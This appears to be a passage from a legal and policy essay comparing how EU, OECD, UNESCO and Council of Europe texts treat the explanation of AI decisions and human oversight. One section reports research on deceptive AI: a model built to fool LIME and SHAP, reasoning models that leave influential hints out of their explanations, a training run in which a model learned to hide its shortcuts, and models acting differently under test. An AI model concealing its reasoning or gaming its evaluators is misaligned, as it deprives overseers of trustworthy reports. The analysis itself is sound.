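The argument from purpose is strong, since an explanation that nobody can act on is hardly "meaningful". But Article 86 covers the system's role and the main elements of the decision, and does not mention the "logic involved". An employer who bought a hiring program may also not know whether its training data were biased. BEUC argues for consumers, and in places it describes the right it would like to see. It has asked for official guidelines on Article 86. According to IAPP's *A view from Brussels* (2026), a column published by an association of privacy professionals, the Commission and the European Data Protection Board were working in June on joint guidelines about how the AI Act and the GDPR apply together. People also need an authority to complain to, and the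 Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) found that several member states had still not appointed theirs after the July amendment.

### A benefits claim that scores 68

Suppose a benefits office uses a program that has learned from past claims how many risk points to give each new one. (If officials had chosen the points themselves, the treaty might not apply, because the Council of Europe distinguishes AI from software that only follows rules written by people.) A claim with 60 points or more gets a flag, and the office's computer stops the payment until an official has checked the claim.

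One claim scores 68:

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| First late filing | 15 |
| Second late filing | 15 |
| Change of address | 20 |
| Irregular income | 18 |
| Total | 68 |

The claimant can prove that one of the forms arrived on time and lay in the office's post room for a week. How she can use this proof depends on the letter she receives.

The letter might list late filings, a change of address and irregular income as factors. She can see that the office has a wrong date, but she cannot tell whether correcting it would change the decision.

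The explanation might instead contain a counterfactual. With one fewer late filing, her claim would have scored 53 and the office would not have flagged it. She would then know that her proof is enough to clear the flag.

But the counterfactual is also selective. She would have scored 48 without the change of address and 50 with regular income, so removing any one of the items would have changed the decision. An office that does not want to discuss why it penalises people for moving house can write a truthful letter that mentions only the late filing.

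The third possibility is to give her the full set of weights and the threshold. She can then add up the points herself, find all the counterfactuals, and object to the rule as well as the data. For example, she could question why moving house counts against her more than filing late, when people in short-term rentals move often through no fault of their own. She would need to see the 20 points to make that argument.

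The office can fairly reply that dishonest claimants would also read the table and stop reporting their moves. This is a reason to withhold some weights in fraud detection, but a weak one for items the office records itself, such as filing dates.

No court has ruled on a case like this, so the following table gives an interpretation of the texts. The treaty binds states, so the question there is whether a national rule requiring only this much would be adequate.

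| Text | List of factors | Counterfactual | Full weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD 1.3(iii), on understanding | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| OECD 1.3(iv), on challenge | Probably not | Yes, for an error in the data | Yes |
| UNESCO paragraph 40 | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Treaty Article 8, on transparency | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Treaty Article 14, on remedies | Probably not | Probably | Yes |
| GDPR after the 2025 ruling | Probably not | Probably, if the office also lists the data it used | Probably, because the sum is simple |
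| AI Act Article 86, where it applies | Perhaps, if the office adds the program's role | Perhaps, if the office adds the program's role | Yes, if the office adds the program's role |

The list fits Article 8 well because the Council of Europe gives a list of factors as an example of transparency in sensitive fields, but it fits the GDPR poorly. According to the Court of Justice's press release, people must be able to understand how a company used their data as well as which data it used. The counterfactual names one item and leaves out the others, although people are entitled to know all the personal data that went into the decision.

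The Court's remark was about complex formulas that people cannot follow. It does not rule out giving the full weights here, because anybody can follow an addition of four numbers.

To satisfy Article 86, the office would also have to say that the program alone triggered the flag and that the payment stopped automatically. But Article 86 would probably not apply here, because the GDPR already covers a fully automatic stop. If an official decided on each flag before the payment stopped, the GDPR right might no longer apply, and Article 86 would become important.

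To get the money, she needs someone at the office who can delete the 15 points and release the payment. None of the three letters does this, so the staff member UNESCO calls for matters as much as the explanation.

### The same claim under an opaque model

The office now replaces the points table with a model that uses 300 pieces of information about each claimant. The model gives this claim a risk score of 0.81, and the office flags every claim that scores 0.70 or higher.

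The full weights are now useless to her. The model may contain millions of them, and each helps to process many items at once, so none is specific to a change of address. The list of factors has also become less informative. Nearly all of the 300 items may have had some small influence, and which ones rank highest depends on the office's ranking method.

The counterfactual is the most reliable explanation here. The office can remove one late filing from her data, run the model again and report that the risk falls to 0.64, which is too low for a flag. It does not need to understand the model to do this. If it reports the result honestly, the statement is true of the model, and she can still use her proof about the post room.

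Even so, she has lost quite a lot compared with the points table, where a late filing takes 15 points off everybody's score. In the model, a late filing might count heavily against her because she has also moved house, but not count against her neighbour at all. Her counterfactual therefore tells her about her own claim without revealing a rule she could criticise. The office also can't give her a complete set of counterfactuals. If the items are simple yes-or-no facts, there are 300 ways to change one of them and 44,850 ways to change two. A computer can try them all, but nobody would read a letter that listed the results.

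The claimant can also no longer check what the office tells her. With the table, she would have noticed a false total. The Austrian customer noticed that something was wrong because a very good credit rating did not fit with a refusal, but if this office wrote 0.64 when the true figure was 0.74, the claimant could not find out. An authority could detect the error by running the model itself. It could also run the model on thousands of claims to see whether people who move house do worse than others. When a model is opaque, challenging the rule therefore falls mostly to whoever has access to the system rather than to the claimant, which makes the Court's insistence on disclosure to an authority more valuable than it first appears.

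### Whether the explanation is true

So far the office has reported what happened when it reran the model. Many explanations are less direct than that, and some are false.

Two popular tools, LIME and SHAP, run a model on many altered copies of a case and use the results to estimate how much each item of information contributed to the decision. The altered copies can look quite unlike real people, and Slack, Hilgard, Jia and colleagues exploited this in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020). Using data about defendants whom COMPAS had assessed, they built a program that judged real people by race but switched to an irrelevant item when it detected an altered copy. The tools often failed to identify race as the main factor. The experiment shows that a company with something to hide could use a standard tool to produce a reassuring chart for a regulator. It does not show that ordinary explanations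 are usually wrong, because the researchers set out to deceive the tools.

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text may leave out what changed the answer. It may therefore fail to explain a decision to a claimant, even though it is in plain language and deals with her case.

Chen, Benton, Radhakrishnan and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether models disclose what influenced their answers in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to test questions and looked at the cases in which a hint changed the model's answer, where a truthful account had to mention the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. Both models are old by the standards of December 2026.

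Training can make the problem worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was applied by mistake to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61 per cent, but this did not mean it took fewer. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

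These shortcuts arose in training tasks unrelated to benefits, but the same thing could plausibly happen at the office. Suppose its supplier trains the model to write explanations that reviewers find acceptable, and reviewers dislike any mention of a change of address. The model might learn to write letters they prefer by leaving out address changes, while still using them in its decisions.

A better check is to ignore the written reasoning, remove the change of address from the file and see whether the decision changes. Even this could mislead if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently, as Rost reports some recent models do. For a routine benefits decision, this is probably a smaller risk than relying on the written reasoning.

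### If nobody can explain the decision

The Council of Europe acknowledges part of this problem in the treaty's explanatory report, which says that the precise path to an outcome is often "not readily accessible even to those who design or deploy it". The evidence supports this and, if anything, suggests that the report understates the problem. The report describes missing explanations, while the experiments also found explanations that were given but wrong. None of the definitions explicitly requires an explanation to be true of the system, though the Court of Justice came closest with the words "actually applied".

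The texts draw different conclusions from the technical limits on explaining AI systems. The Council of Europe treats transparency as a question of degree, so a government can accept whatever level current technology allows. Under the OECD text, a company does not have to explain an output when doing so is not feasible, although it should still support a challenge to that output. The European expert group asked for other measures when an explanation is not possible, such as records that an auditor can trace.

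UNESCO is stricter. It says AI actors should commit to making their algorithms explainable, and warns in paragraph 37 of its Recommendation that a lack of transparency "limits the areas in which these systems can be legally used". This suggests that an office may have to do without a model it cannot explain.

The Court of Justice seems closer to UNESCO, since it ruled that complexity is no excuse for failing to explain a decision. It said that a company must explain the principles it actually applied, but also suggested that a counterfactual might be enough. With a points table, a company can provide both. With an opaque model, it can supply the counterfactual even though nobody knows the principles, and a court will eventually have to decide whether that is enough.

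The best argument for leniency is that the opaque model may be more accurate. If it wrongly stops far fewer payments than the points table, most claimants are better off with it, including many who would never have managed to challenge a wrong decision. This is a serious argument, but the office should have to prove that the model is more accurate, because a complicated or secret system is not necessarily accurate. Rost cites a study by Dressel and Farid in which COMPAS predicted reoffending only marginally better than untrained volunteers, and a simple formula using only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions did about as well as COMPAS.

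## Human oversight: who oversees what, and with what power

The benefits claimant still needs an official who can release her payment, however good the explanation in her letter is. The demand for human oversight is partly a demand for people like that official. The main texts all mention oversight but mean different things by it. For UNESCO, oversight is largely about who is responsible for an AI system. The OECD calls for people to be able to override a system or take it out of service. The Council of Europe treaty relies mainly on regulators, auditors and other institutions, while the AI Act focuses on a person who watches a particular system and can correct it.

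An organisation can meet one of these demands and neglect the others. For example, a bank may accept legal responsibility for everything its lending program does, although no employee reviews a decision before it goes out.

### Responsibility and the last word

Under paragraph 35 of the UNESCO Recommendation, member states should ensure that responsibility for an AI system can always be attributed to a person or an "existing" legal entity. The word "existing" seems to rule out a law that makes the AI system itself a legal person and holds it responsible. UNESCO concludes from this that human oversight includes "inclusive public oversight" as well as oversight by individuals. It does not define public oversight, but paragraph 43 gives some idea of it by calling for audits, impact assessments and protection for whistle-blowers.

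Attributing responsibility is different from overseeing a system, because a court can establish which company was responsible for an accident even if nobody was watching the system at the time. The two ideas probably appear together because the prospect of liability gives the company a reason to watch, but paragraph 35 does not require the company to have somebody who can step in.

Under paragraph 36, people may hand control to AI "in limited contexts" because it works better, as long as the decision is theirs and they remain accountable. A system can therefore run on its own once they have decided to let it.

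Paragraph 26 is stricter. If the effects of a decision are irreversible or difficult to reverse, or if it may be a matter of life and death, "final human determination should apply". A person has to make the decision, so a right to object afterwards is not enough. Paragraph 36 repeats this for life-and-death decisions, but only "as a rule". The difference matters for a car that brakes automatically when a child runs into the road. No driver could confirm the braking in time, so a literal reading of paragraph 26 would prohibit it even though it saves lives. The words "as a rule" allow it, but a government could use the same words to justify exceptions for worse reasons, because UNESCO does not list which exceptions are permissible.

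"Difficult to reverse" could cover many ordinary official decisions, such as deporting someone or demolishing a house. Stopping a benefit is probably also difficult to reverse if the claimant loses her flat in the meantime, even though the office can pay the money later.

### The power to switch a system off

Under OECD principle 1.2(b), AI actors should have safeguards "such as capacity for human agency and oversight". The words "such as" allow a company to choose a different safeguard, and "capacity" means that oversight only has to be possible. Until the 2024 revision, the example was "human determination", which suggests that a person decides. Under the new wording, it may be enough for a person to supervise.

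The revision also linked these safeguards to misuse. For instance, a firm that sells a writing assistant for schools should be able to act if people start using it to write threats.

OECD principle 1.4(b) more concretely calls for mechanisms to override, repair or decommission a system safely if it risks causing undue harm or shows "undesired behaviour". "Override" may cover a single output, but repair and decommissioning concern the whole system. A hospital that can shut down a faulty program for prioritising patients would therefore probably satisfy this principle, even if nurses could not change an individual patient's priority.

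Principle 1.4(b) does not mention people either. The words "by human interaction" appear only in the OECD's background note on the revision. An automatic cut-out could therefore satisfy the principle. This is sometimes better than relying on human intervention, for example when a trading program can lose a fortune before anyone can react, but someone still has to decide in advance what size of loss should trigger the cut-out.

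### Oversight by institutions

Article 8 of the treaty obliges each party to have adequate oversight requirements. The Council of Europe's explanatory report describes oversight as the mechanisms, processes and frameworks that monitor, evaluate and guide activities throughout a system's life. Its examples include laws, codes of practice, audits, certification, data protection authorities, consumer agencies, public consultations, and education and awareness programmes.

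Two paragraphs later, the Council of Europe encourages parties to ensure effective and reliable oversight mechanisms, "including human oversight", and a footnote records that the drafters saw an important link with human determination and human agency. Article 8 itself uses only the word "oversight". Article 26 separately covers mechanisms for overseeing compliance with the treaty.

A government could therefore comply with Article 8 by setting up a strong AI inspectorate, without requiring anyone to watch individual systems. This would not necessarily be worse for the public, because an inspectorate can find patterns across thousands of decisions that an official who sees one file at a time can hardly notice. But inspectors usually arrive after the harm is done, and they cannot stop an incorrect decision letter from being sent. That requires someone in the office who can see the letter and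 hold it back.

### The five abilities in Article 14

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the other requirements. The measures must match the risk, the context and the system's level of autonomy. The provider can build them into the system or identify them for the deployer to implement.

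Article 14(4) requires the provider to enable overseers to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate". A recruiter who uses a program to rank job applicants would need to be able to do all five.

Under point (a), she must be able to understand the program's capacities and limitations and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies. If nobody over 50 appears among the top 20 candidates for three months, she should be able to notice. She probably will not be able to if the program shows her only one candidate at a time.

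Under point (b), she must be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. This is an unusual requirement for a provider because it concerns the state of mind of another company's employee. The provider can at least design the program to help, for example by prompting her for her own assessment before showing the ranking.

Point (c) is about interpreting the output correctly. A score of 80 could mean that an applicant did better than 80 per cent of earlier applicants, or that the applicant has an estimated 80 per cent chance of succeeding in the job. A recruiter who confuses the two may reject good applicants while believing that she is following the program.

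Point (d) comes closest to giving someone the power the benefits claimant needs them to have. The recruiter must be able to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the program, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. She should be able to reinstate an applicant who has already been automatically rejected. She has little real power to do this if her employer demands a two-page justification every time she departs from the ranking.

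Under point (e), she must be able to intervene in the program's operation or use a stop button or similar procedure to halt it in a safe state. A ranking program can stop at any moment without hurting anyone, but suddenly halting a system that controls a town's water supply may be more dangerous than the fault that prompted the halt, so the provider has to work out what a safe state is.

Bauer (2026) points out in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that Article 14 requires that a person be able to override the system, not that a person be present. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, argues that a regulator has no good way to verify this ability and can observe only procedure, such as whether the company assigned and trained someone. This is largely right, although an authority could insert wrong outputs and see whether anyone catches them. It could also count how often recruiters override the program,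 but a low number would prove little, because the program might be right most of the time.

### Two people for a face match

Article 14(5) adds a rule for remote biometric identification. This is the recognition of people at a distance, usually without their active involvement, for example by comparing their faces with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. If a stadium lawfully used cameras to look for banned fans, two qualified employees would each have to confirm a match before staff turned the person away.

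The second check is valuable only if it is independent. Suppose each employee wrongly confirms one false match in ten. If they judge independently, both will confirm about one in a hundred. If the second employee always trusts the first, the figure stays at one in ten. The Act requires separate verification, but according to its preamble, one of the two people can be the system's operator, and automatically logging both checks can be enough, although a log doesn't establish that both people looked carefully.

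The rule also has a large exception for police, migration, border control and asylum uses, where it does not apply if two checks are disproportionate under EU or national law. These are the uses in which a false match can most easily deprive someone of their liberty, so the exception may remove the rule where people need it most.

### What the deployer has to do

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Authority is needed because a stop button is useless if nobody is allowed to press it, but it is probably the hardest of these for an employer to accept. A junior recruiter who understands the program perfectly still cannot oversee it if only her manager can depart from its ranking of candidates.

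The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system works. If the deployer has reason to believe that the system presents a risk even when staff use it as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authority. It must report serious incidents immediately and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. An employer must tell the affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

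The deployer can otherwise organise its staff as it likes. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 limits how many decisions one person can oversee or sets a minimum time for each. A company could put a single well-trained recruiter in charge of 50,000 applications. At one minute per application, she would need about 21 working weeks to look at them all. An authority that objected would have to rely on general words such as "effectively" and "necessary support".

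### Why a reviewer does not change the risk class

According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider cannot avoid the high-risk duties by having a person confirm every output. The classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which human review does not change. A program for ranking job applicants is therefore normally high-risk whether the employer follows the ranking automatically or discusses every applicant first.

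This reading makes sense because human oversight is one of the requirements for high-risk systems. If oversight took a system out of the high-risk class, any provider that complied with Article 14 would no longer have to comply with it.

Under the draft, a system stays in the high-risk class even if a human reviewer has full power to overturn every output. Bauer describes a less strict rule, under which a reviewer makes no difference if that person cannot in fact overturn the output.

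The reviewer's role can still matter indirectly. Article 6(3) of the AI Act exempts a system in a listed use if it only performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, detects patterns in earlier decisions or prepares an assessment. How people work with the system can help show that its task is this limited.

In an example from the European Commission, a program that gives an official the legal provisions and internal guidelines relevant to a benefits decision may count as preparation. A program that recommends a decision on the individual claim does more than prepare, even if the official makes the final decision. Scoring or ranking is likely to go beyond a narrow procedural task, and so is labelling documents as "useful" or "less useful". A system that profiles people, which means evaluating personal aspects such as their reliability or performance at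 work, does not qualify for any of the exemptions.

The exemption for programs that compare a finished decision with earlier ones depends on "proper human review" before the program's result influences or replaces that decision. The European Commission interprets this as a meaningful and comprehensive review, in which the reviewer considers the program's result together with the material behind the original decision. A manager who sees only a red flag beside a colleague's name cannot do this, so the program must also provide information about the discrepancy.

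The provider decides for itself whether an exemption applies, subject to supervision by the authorities. The draft is not binding, and the European Commission invited comments on it until 23 July 2026, so the details may change.

### In the loop, on the loop and in command

The European expert group's guidelines distinguish three approaches to oversight. A human in the loop can intervene in every decision cycle of the system, which the group considered neither possible nor desirable in many cases. A human on the loop can intervene during the system's design and monitors its operation. A human in command oversees the system's overall activity, including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and decides whether, when and how to use it.

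In a hospital that uses AI to read X-rays, a radiologist who can change each report is in the loop. An engineer who monitors the error rate and adjusts the software is on the loop. The hospital's managers are in command if they can decide, for example, to use the software only for adults.

The guidelines also require that public enforcers be able to exercise oversight within their mandate. They add that, other things being equal, the less oversight people can exercise over a system, the more extensive testing and stricter governance it needs. This advice is useful for companies whose systems act too fast for anyone to follow each decision.

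The guidelines' definition of a human in the loop does not specify whether decisions must wait for human review. If a radiologist is ill, one hospital might hold reports until she returns, while another sends them out without her review. She "can intervene" in every decision at both hospitals, but a patient is much safer from an unchecked report at the first.

### Gates and switches

The central distinction in the taxonomy Baum and Laux (2026) propose in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* is whether the decision waits for the person. They define a human in the loop as someone whose contribution the process needs to produce an effective decision. A human on the loop is outside a process that produces decisions by default, but can prevent, change or override them. They compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch.

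A mandatory signature is a gate even if the signer never reads anything, and a period for objections is a switch even if people object often. When the energy company changed its settings so that drafts went out after a minute, its employee went from being a gate to being a switch, although she saw the same drafts on the same screen. Baum and Laux find this change in a well-known scale of automation by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens. At level 5 the computer acts if a person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless a person vetoes in time. On the scale, this is one more step towards automation, but it changes the person's role completely.

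Overseers' power depends partly on when they can intervene. Some can stop a decision before it takes effect. Others review decisions later, perhaps in a weekly audit, and can only improve future ones. People can also set limits before the system runs and revise them after seeing how it behaves. Baum and Laux treat all of these as forms of being "on the loop".

Under this distinction, UNESCO's "final human determination" requires a gate. The two-person check in the AI Act is also a gate, since the deployer may not act without it. The mechanisms in OECD principle 1.4(b) and the stop button in Article 14(4) are switches. The staff member in paragraph 38 of the UNESCO Recommendation, who can review and correct a decision after a complaint, fits the taxonomy less well. He changes a decision that has already taken effect, whereas later reviewers in the taxonomy change only how the system behaves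 in future. For someone whose payment has stopped, this may be the most important power.

### The GDPR and the AI Act compared

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented to it.

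Baum and Laux argue that Article 22 of the GDPR and Article 14 of the EU AI Act require different things. As worded, Article 22 is about whether a person took part in the decision, so requiring human approval before a decision takes effect satisfies it. Article 14 is about whether people can oversee the system effectively, which requires someone who is prepared and able to intervene. Baum and Laux define a human overseer as a person who is systematically prepared to monitor a process consciously and intervene in it, and who is in a position to do so, in order to reduce the risks substantially. A clerk who clicks "approve" 400 times a day without reading takes part in every decision but does not meet this definition. Someone who is ready and able to intervene can therefore protect people better than someone who approves every decision carelessly.

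The point about the clerk is correct, but the articles differ less in practice. Guidelines issued by the EU's data protection authorities in 2018 require the person involved in a decision to have the authority and competence to change it, so the clerk's clicks would not be enough under Article 22 either. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. Having a bank employee at the end of the process does not necessarily change this. Article 22 also lets people demand human intervention and contest the result when a company relies on the exception for contracts or consent.

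The two-person check in Article 14 makes human confirmation a necessary step in the decision, whereas Baum and Laux argue that an overseer, in that role, is never a necessary part of it. They do not set out to explain the Act's terms, so they have not misread the law. However, EU lawmakers use "human oversight" both for overseeing a system and for giving the confirmation a decision requires.

Often the same person makes a decision and oversees the program that informs it. For example, a recruiter who chooses from a ranked list of candidates also has to oversee the program that ranked them. Baum and Laux warn that running a process can leave her without the distance she needs to criticise it. They suggest a second, independent overseer who looks at patterns across many decisions, or a design that shows her where her judgement departs from an independent benchmark.

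An overseer can lose distance from the system even without such a double role. Baum and Laux describe a clinician who supervises a warning system in intensive care and has gradually learned to recognise dangerous cases the way the system does. She can override every alert, but she may well overlook the same patients the system misses. None of the five main texts explicitly requires an overseer to have a source of information independent of the system.

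The two EU laws also differ in how adding a human reviewer affects a company's obligations. Under the GDPR, genuine human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22, so the person affected loses that article's protection. An employer that adds a careful reviewer to its hiring program may therefore have fewer obligations under the GDPR, but the program remains high-risk under the AI Act and the employer keeps all its duties under that law.

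### A hard case: six thousand purchasing steps an hour

A manufacturer uses an AI agent to buy parts and office supplies. The agent compares offers, negotiates with suppliers, places orders and pays, taking 6,000 steps an hour. One employee watches a dashboard that shows total spending, the number of orders and alerts. She can stop the agent with a button.

She would have 0.6 seconds to look at each step, which is too little time to judge each one. If the agent starts buying the wrong screws and she notices after five minutes, it will have taken another 500 steps by then. The button stops further orders but does not cancel those suppliers have already accepted.

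| Text | Does the arrangement satisfy it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| UNESCO paragraphs 35 and 36 | Yes, if the company accepts responsibility and can trace what happened | The company chose to hand over control in a limited context |
| UNESCO paragraph 26 | For most purchases | A person has to decide on those that are difficult to reverse, such as a ten-year contract |
| OECD principle 1.2(b) | Uncertain | The dashboard may show too little for her to oversee anything |
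| OECD principle 1.4(b) | Probably, if the agent stops safely | Somebody can override the agent and shut it down |
| EU expert group's guidelines | Partly | She is on the loop, but the company also needs thorough testing and strict governance |
| Treaty Article 8 | Probably does not apply | Buying screws rarely affects human rights, and the duty would fall on the state |
| AI Act Article 14 | Usually does not apply; probably not satisfied if it does | She can stop the agent but cannot assess or override individual decisions |
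| GDPR Article 22 | Usually does not apply; not satisfied if it does, unless an exception covers the decision | She takes no part in individual decisions |

The arrangement best meets the standards of the texts that call only for responsibility or an off switch. The AI Act's human oversight requirements go further but apply only to high-risk systems. The European Commission regards the list of high-risk uses as exhaustive, and ordinary purchasing is not on it.

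The agent could still become a high-risk system if it also chose freelance engineers, because the list covers the selection of people for work, including access to self-employment. The provider could not avoid this by splitting the selection into small, harmless-looking tasks, because the European Commission treats an agent's linked actions as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose.

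Advertising can have the same effect. If a provider presents its agent as suitable for all kinds of business tasks and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission takes the intended purpose to include those uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the sales material promotes them. The provider might then have to meet Article 14 even though this customer uses the agent only to buy screws.

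In that case the dashboard would probably be inadequate. Total spending can look normal while the agent pays twice as much for one item and half as much for another, so the employee cannot reliably detect anomalies. She also cannot override a decision "in any particular situation" if she never learns of it. The provider could cite the words "as appropriate and proportionate", and no reasonable authority would expect her to approve every price comparison. But Article 14 also ties the measures to the system's autonomy, and this agent is highly autonomous.

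Article 22 of the GDPR could apply if the agent stops buying from a self-employed carpenter who depends on the company's orders, because losing them could affect her significantly. The employee at the dashboard could have stopped the agent but took no part in the decision, so the decision was probably based solely on automated processing.

Under Baum and Laux's definitions, the employee is on the loop but probably not a human overseer, because she cannot substantially reduce the risks. They expect many overseers who can only react to fail because AI agents are fast, opaque and operate at scale, but they think limits set in advance may still work.

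The company could apply this without slowing the agent down much. Suppose 120 of the 6,000 steps are orders, and three of those are worth more than 10,000 euros. If the agent must wait for the employee to approve those three, she has up to 20 minutes for each. The company could also cap hourly spending, restrict the agent to approved suppliers, and hold every payment for an hour so that she has time to cancel the smaller orders.

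These limits only cover problems that somebody foresaw. An agent that split a 60,000-euro purchase into twelve orders of 5,000 euros would never need her approval, and if it spread them over a day, it might also stay under the hourly cap. So someone also has to review the orders together from time to time and have the authority to change the limits.

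## How human oversight left the text of the Council of Europe treaty

The Council of Europe treaty requires "oversight", which regulators and auditors can provide without anyone reviewing individual decisions. An early draft gave people a right to have a human review certain decisions and, where appropriate, the option of dealing with a human instead of a machine, but the final text includes neither.

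### The wording, draft by draft

Amoroso (2025), in *Is There a Human Oversight Requirement in the AI Framework Convention?*, traces the idea of requiring human oversight to a feasibility study published in December 2020 by the committee that did the preparatory work for the treaty. The committee listed "sufficient human control and oversight" among the principles that matter for human rights but that existing law did not explicitly guarantee. In its final paper a year later, it wanted the treaty to contain at least "a mandatory right to human review" of decisions that AI takes or informs in the public sector.

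The negotiations began with the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a restricted document that the chair of the negotiating committee proposed in June 2022. Article 7 would have given people a right to human review of decisions that an AI system took or substantially informed, if those decisions affected their human rights, legal rights or interests. The draft covered companies, such as banks, as well as public authorities. But national law would have determined when people could use this right, and governments could have restricted it for reasons such as national security or the country's economic well-being.

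Japan, which took part as an observer, objected early. In the Council of Europe's *Compilation of Comments on the Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), it listed human review and the option of dealing with a human among 16 provisions it considered "too ambitious" and doubtful in practice.

Both survived in the Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), published that January, but the right to human review now covered only decisions affecting human rights and fundamental freedoms. Suppose a program refuses a café's application to put tables on the pavement. Under the 2022 wording, the owner could probably have demanded a human review. Under the new wording, the government could reply that no human right was at stake.

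The Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (July 2023) replaced the right to human review with "effective procedural guarantees, safeguards and rights" for people affected by AI decisions. It kept the option of dealing with a human. An asterisk marked the whole article as a proposal by the chair that the committee had not yet discussed, so the governments had not necessarily agreed to the deletion.

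The draft of 18 December 2023 no longer included the option of dealing with a human, but it brought back human review in a weaker form. Article 15(1) opened with the words "Recognising the importance of human review", followed by the general guarantees. According to Amoroso, this reference was in brackets, which negotiators use for wording still in dispute, but in the published draft the brackets enclose only the alternative word "oversight". The negotiators may therefore have been closer to agreement on "human review" than his account suggests, although every provision was still open to objections.

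They also removed these words in the final round. Article 15(1) now requires effective procedural guarantees if an AI system "significantly impacts upon the enjoyment of human rights", and each party judges for itself which impacts are significant. Article 15(2) contains only the duty to notify people that they are dealing with AI.

### Objections, and the question of who wanted the change

The Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights objected on 13 March 2024, the day before the last negotiating session ended. She wanted the treaty to explicitly protect "the right to human review of automated decisions".

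The Parliamentary Assembly, which consists of members of national parliaments, also tried to restore the reference. In *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, its rapporteur, Ævarsdóttir (2024), proposed adding "human review" to Article 15(1). She was concerned that governments might misread the threshold of significant impact as meaning that less serious decisions need no human review. The Assembly unanimously supported the addition in April, but its opinion was advisory, and the Committee of Ministers adopted the treaty a month later without the addition.

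Amoroso cites reports that the wording became weaker at the insistence of countries outside the Council of Europe. The United States in particular reportedly opposed any binding language on human involvement in AI decisions. Critics saw this as the Europeans trading stronger obligations for signatures from countries such as the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel.

This is plausible, but the public evidence is limited. Amoroso relies on an article by the news outlet Euractiv. Digital Watch's *Convention on AI faces further dilution following deadlock in negotiations* also mentions the removal of human oversight requirements, but it too summarises a Euractiv report. Euractiv's *EU's AI ambitions at risk* (2023) had already reported on American pressure to weaken the treaty, so much of what the public knows may come from one outlet's sources.

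Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024) describes a different dispute, over a US-led effort to limit the treaty's obligations to public bodies. The talks reached a stalemate over this in January 2024. By then, the right to human review had been missing from the drafts for half a year.

Other governments may have had their own reasons. Japan's early objection is documented, but the compilation of comments from 2022 includes none from the United States. According to Digital Watch, the European Commission also wanted to align the treaty with the AI Act, which has no general right to human review either.

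*Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Stoyanova, 2025) finds that successive drafts lowered the level of protection, but that the public documents from the plenary meetings do not show the positions of individual states. Ævarsdóttir, who could attend the plenary meetings but not those of the confidential drafting group, reports that some final compromises reached the plenary too late for meaningful debate. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) argues that this restricted participation weakened the treaty's democratic legitimacy.

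The drafts show when each phrase was removed, but not who asked for the change or why. The negotiators may have thought that "effective procedural guarantees" already included human review.

### Paragraph 103 and its legal weight

Human oversight remains in paragraph 103 of the explanatory report. The Council of Europe writes there that effective guarantees "should, for instance, include human oversight" if an AI system takes or substantially informs decisions that affect human rights. This includes human review before or after the decision. Where appropriate, the system should also have built-in limits that it cannot override and should respond to its human operator. The people overseeing it should have the necessary competence, training and authority. These details follow the preamble of the AI Act almost word for word.

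Paragraph 103 gives less protection than the zero draft to a benefits claimant whose payment a program has stopped. It describes a safeguard that governments should arrange, whereas the zero draft would have obliged them to give her a right to human review. Neither text requires the review to happen before the payment stops, so she could go without money for weeks under either.

Whether governments have to follow paragraph 103 depends partly on the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which contains the rules for interpreting treaties. Under Article 31, an interpreter starts with the ordinary meaning of the words, in their context and in the light of the treaty's purpose. The context can include agreements and documents that the parties made or accepted when they concluded the treaty. Under Article 32, an interpreter may use supplementary material, such as preparatory work, only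 to confirm that meaning, or to determine it when the first method leaves it unclear or produces an unreasonable result.

There is a good case for treating the explanatory report as context. Government experts helped write it, and no state seems to have formally objected. Ian Sinclair, a leading commentator on the Vienna Convention, used the Council of Europe's explanatory reports as a prime example of such context.

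The Council of Europe states at the beginning of the AI treaty's explanatory report that the report is not "an instrument providing an authoritative interpretation" of the treaty. Amoroso contrasts this with a 2018 protocol on data protection, where the Committee of Ministers expressly made the explanatory report part of the context for interpretation. He therefore treats the AI treaty's report as a supplementary means of interpretation under Article 32 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. An interpreter may still consult it, because "effective procedural guarantees, safeguards and rights" is vague enough to need explaining.

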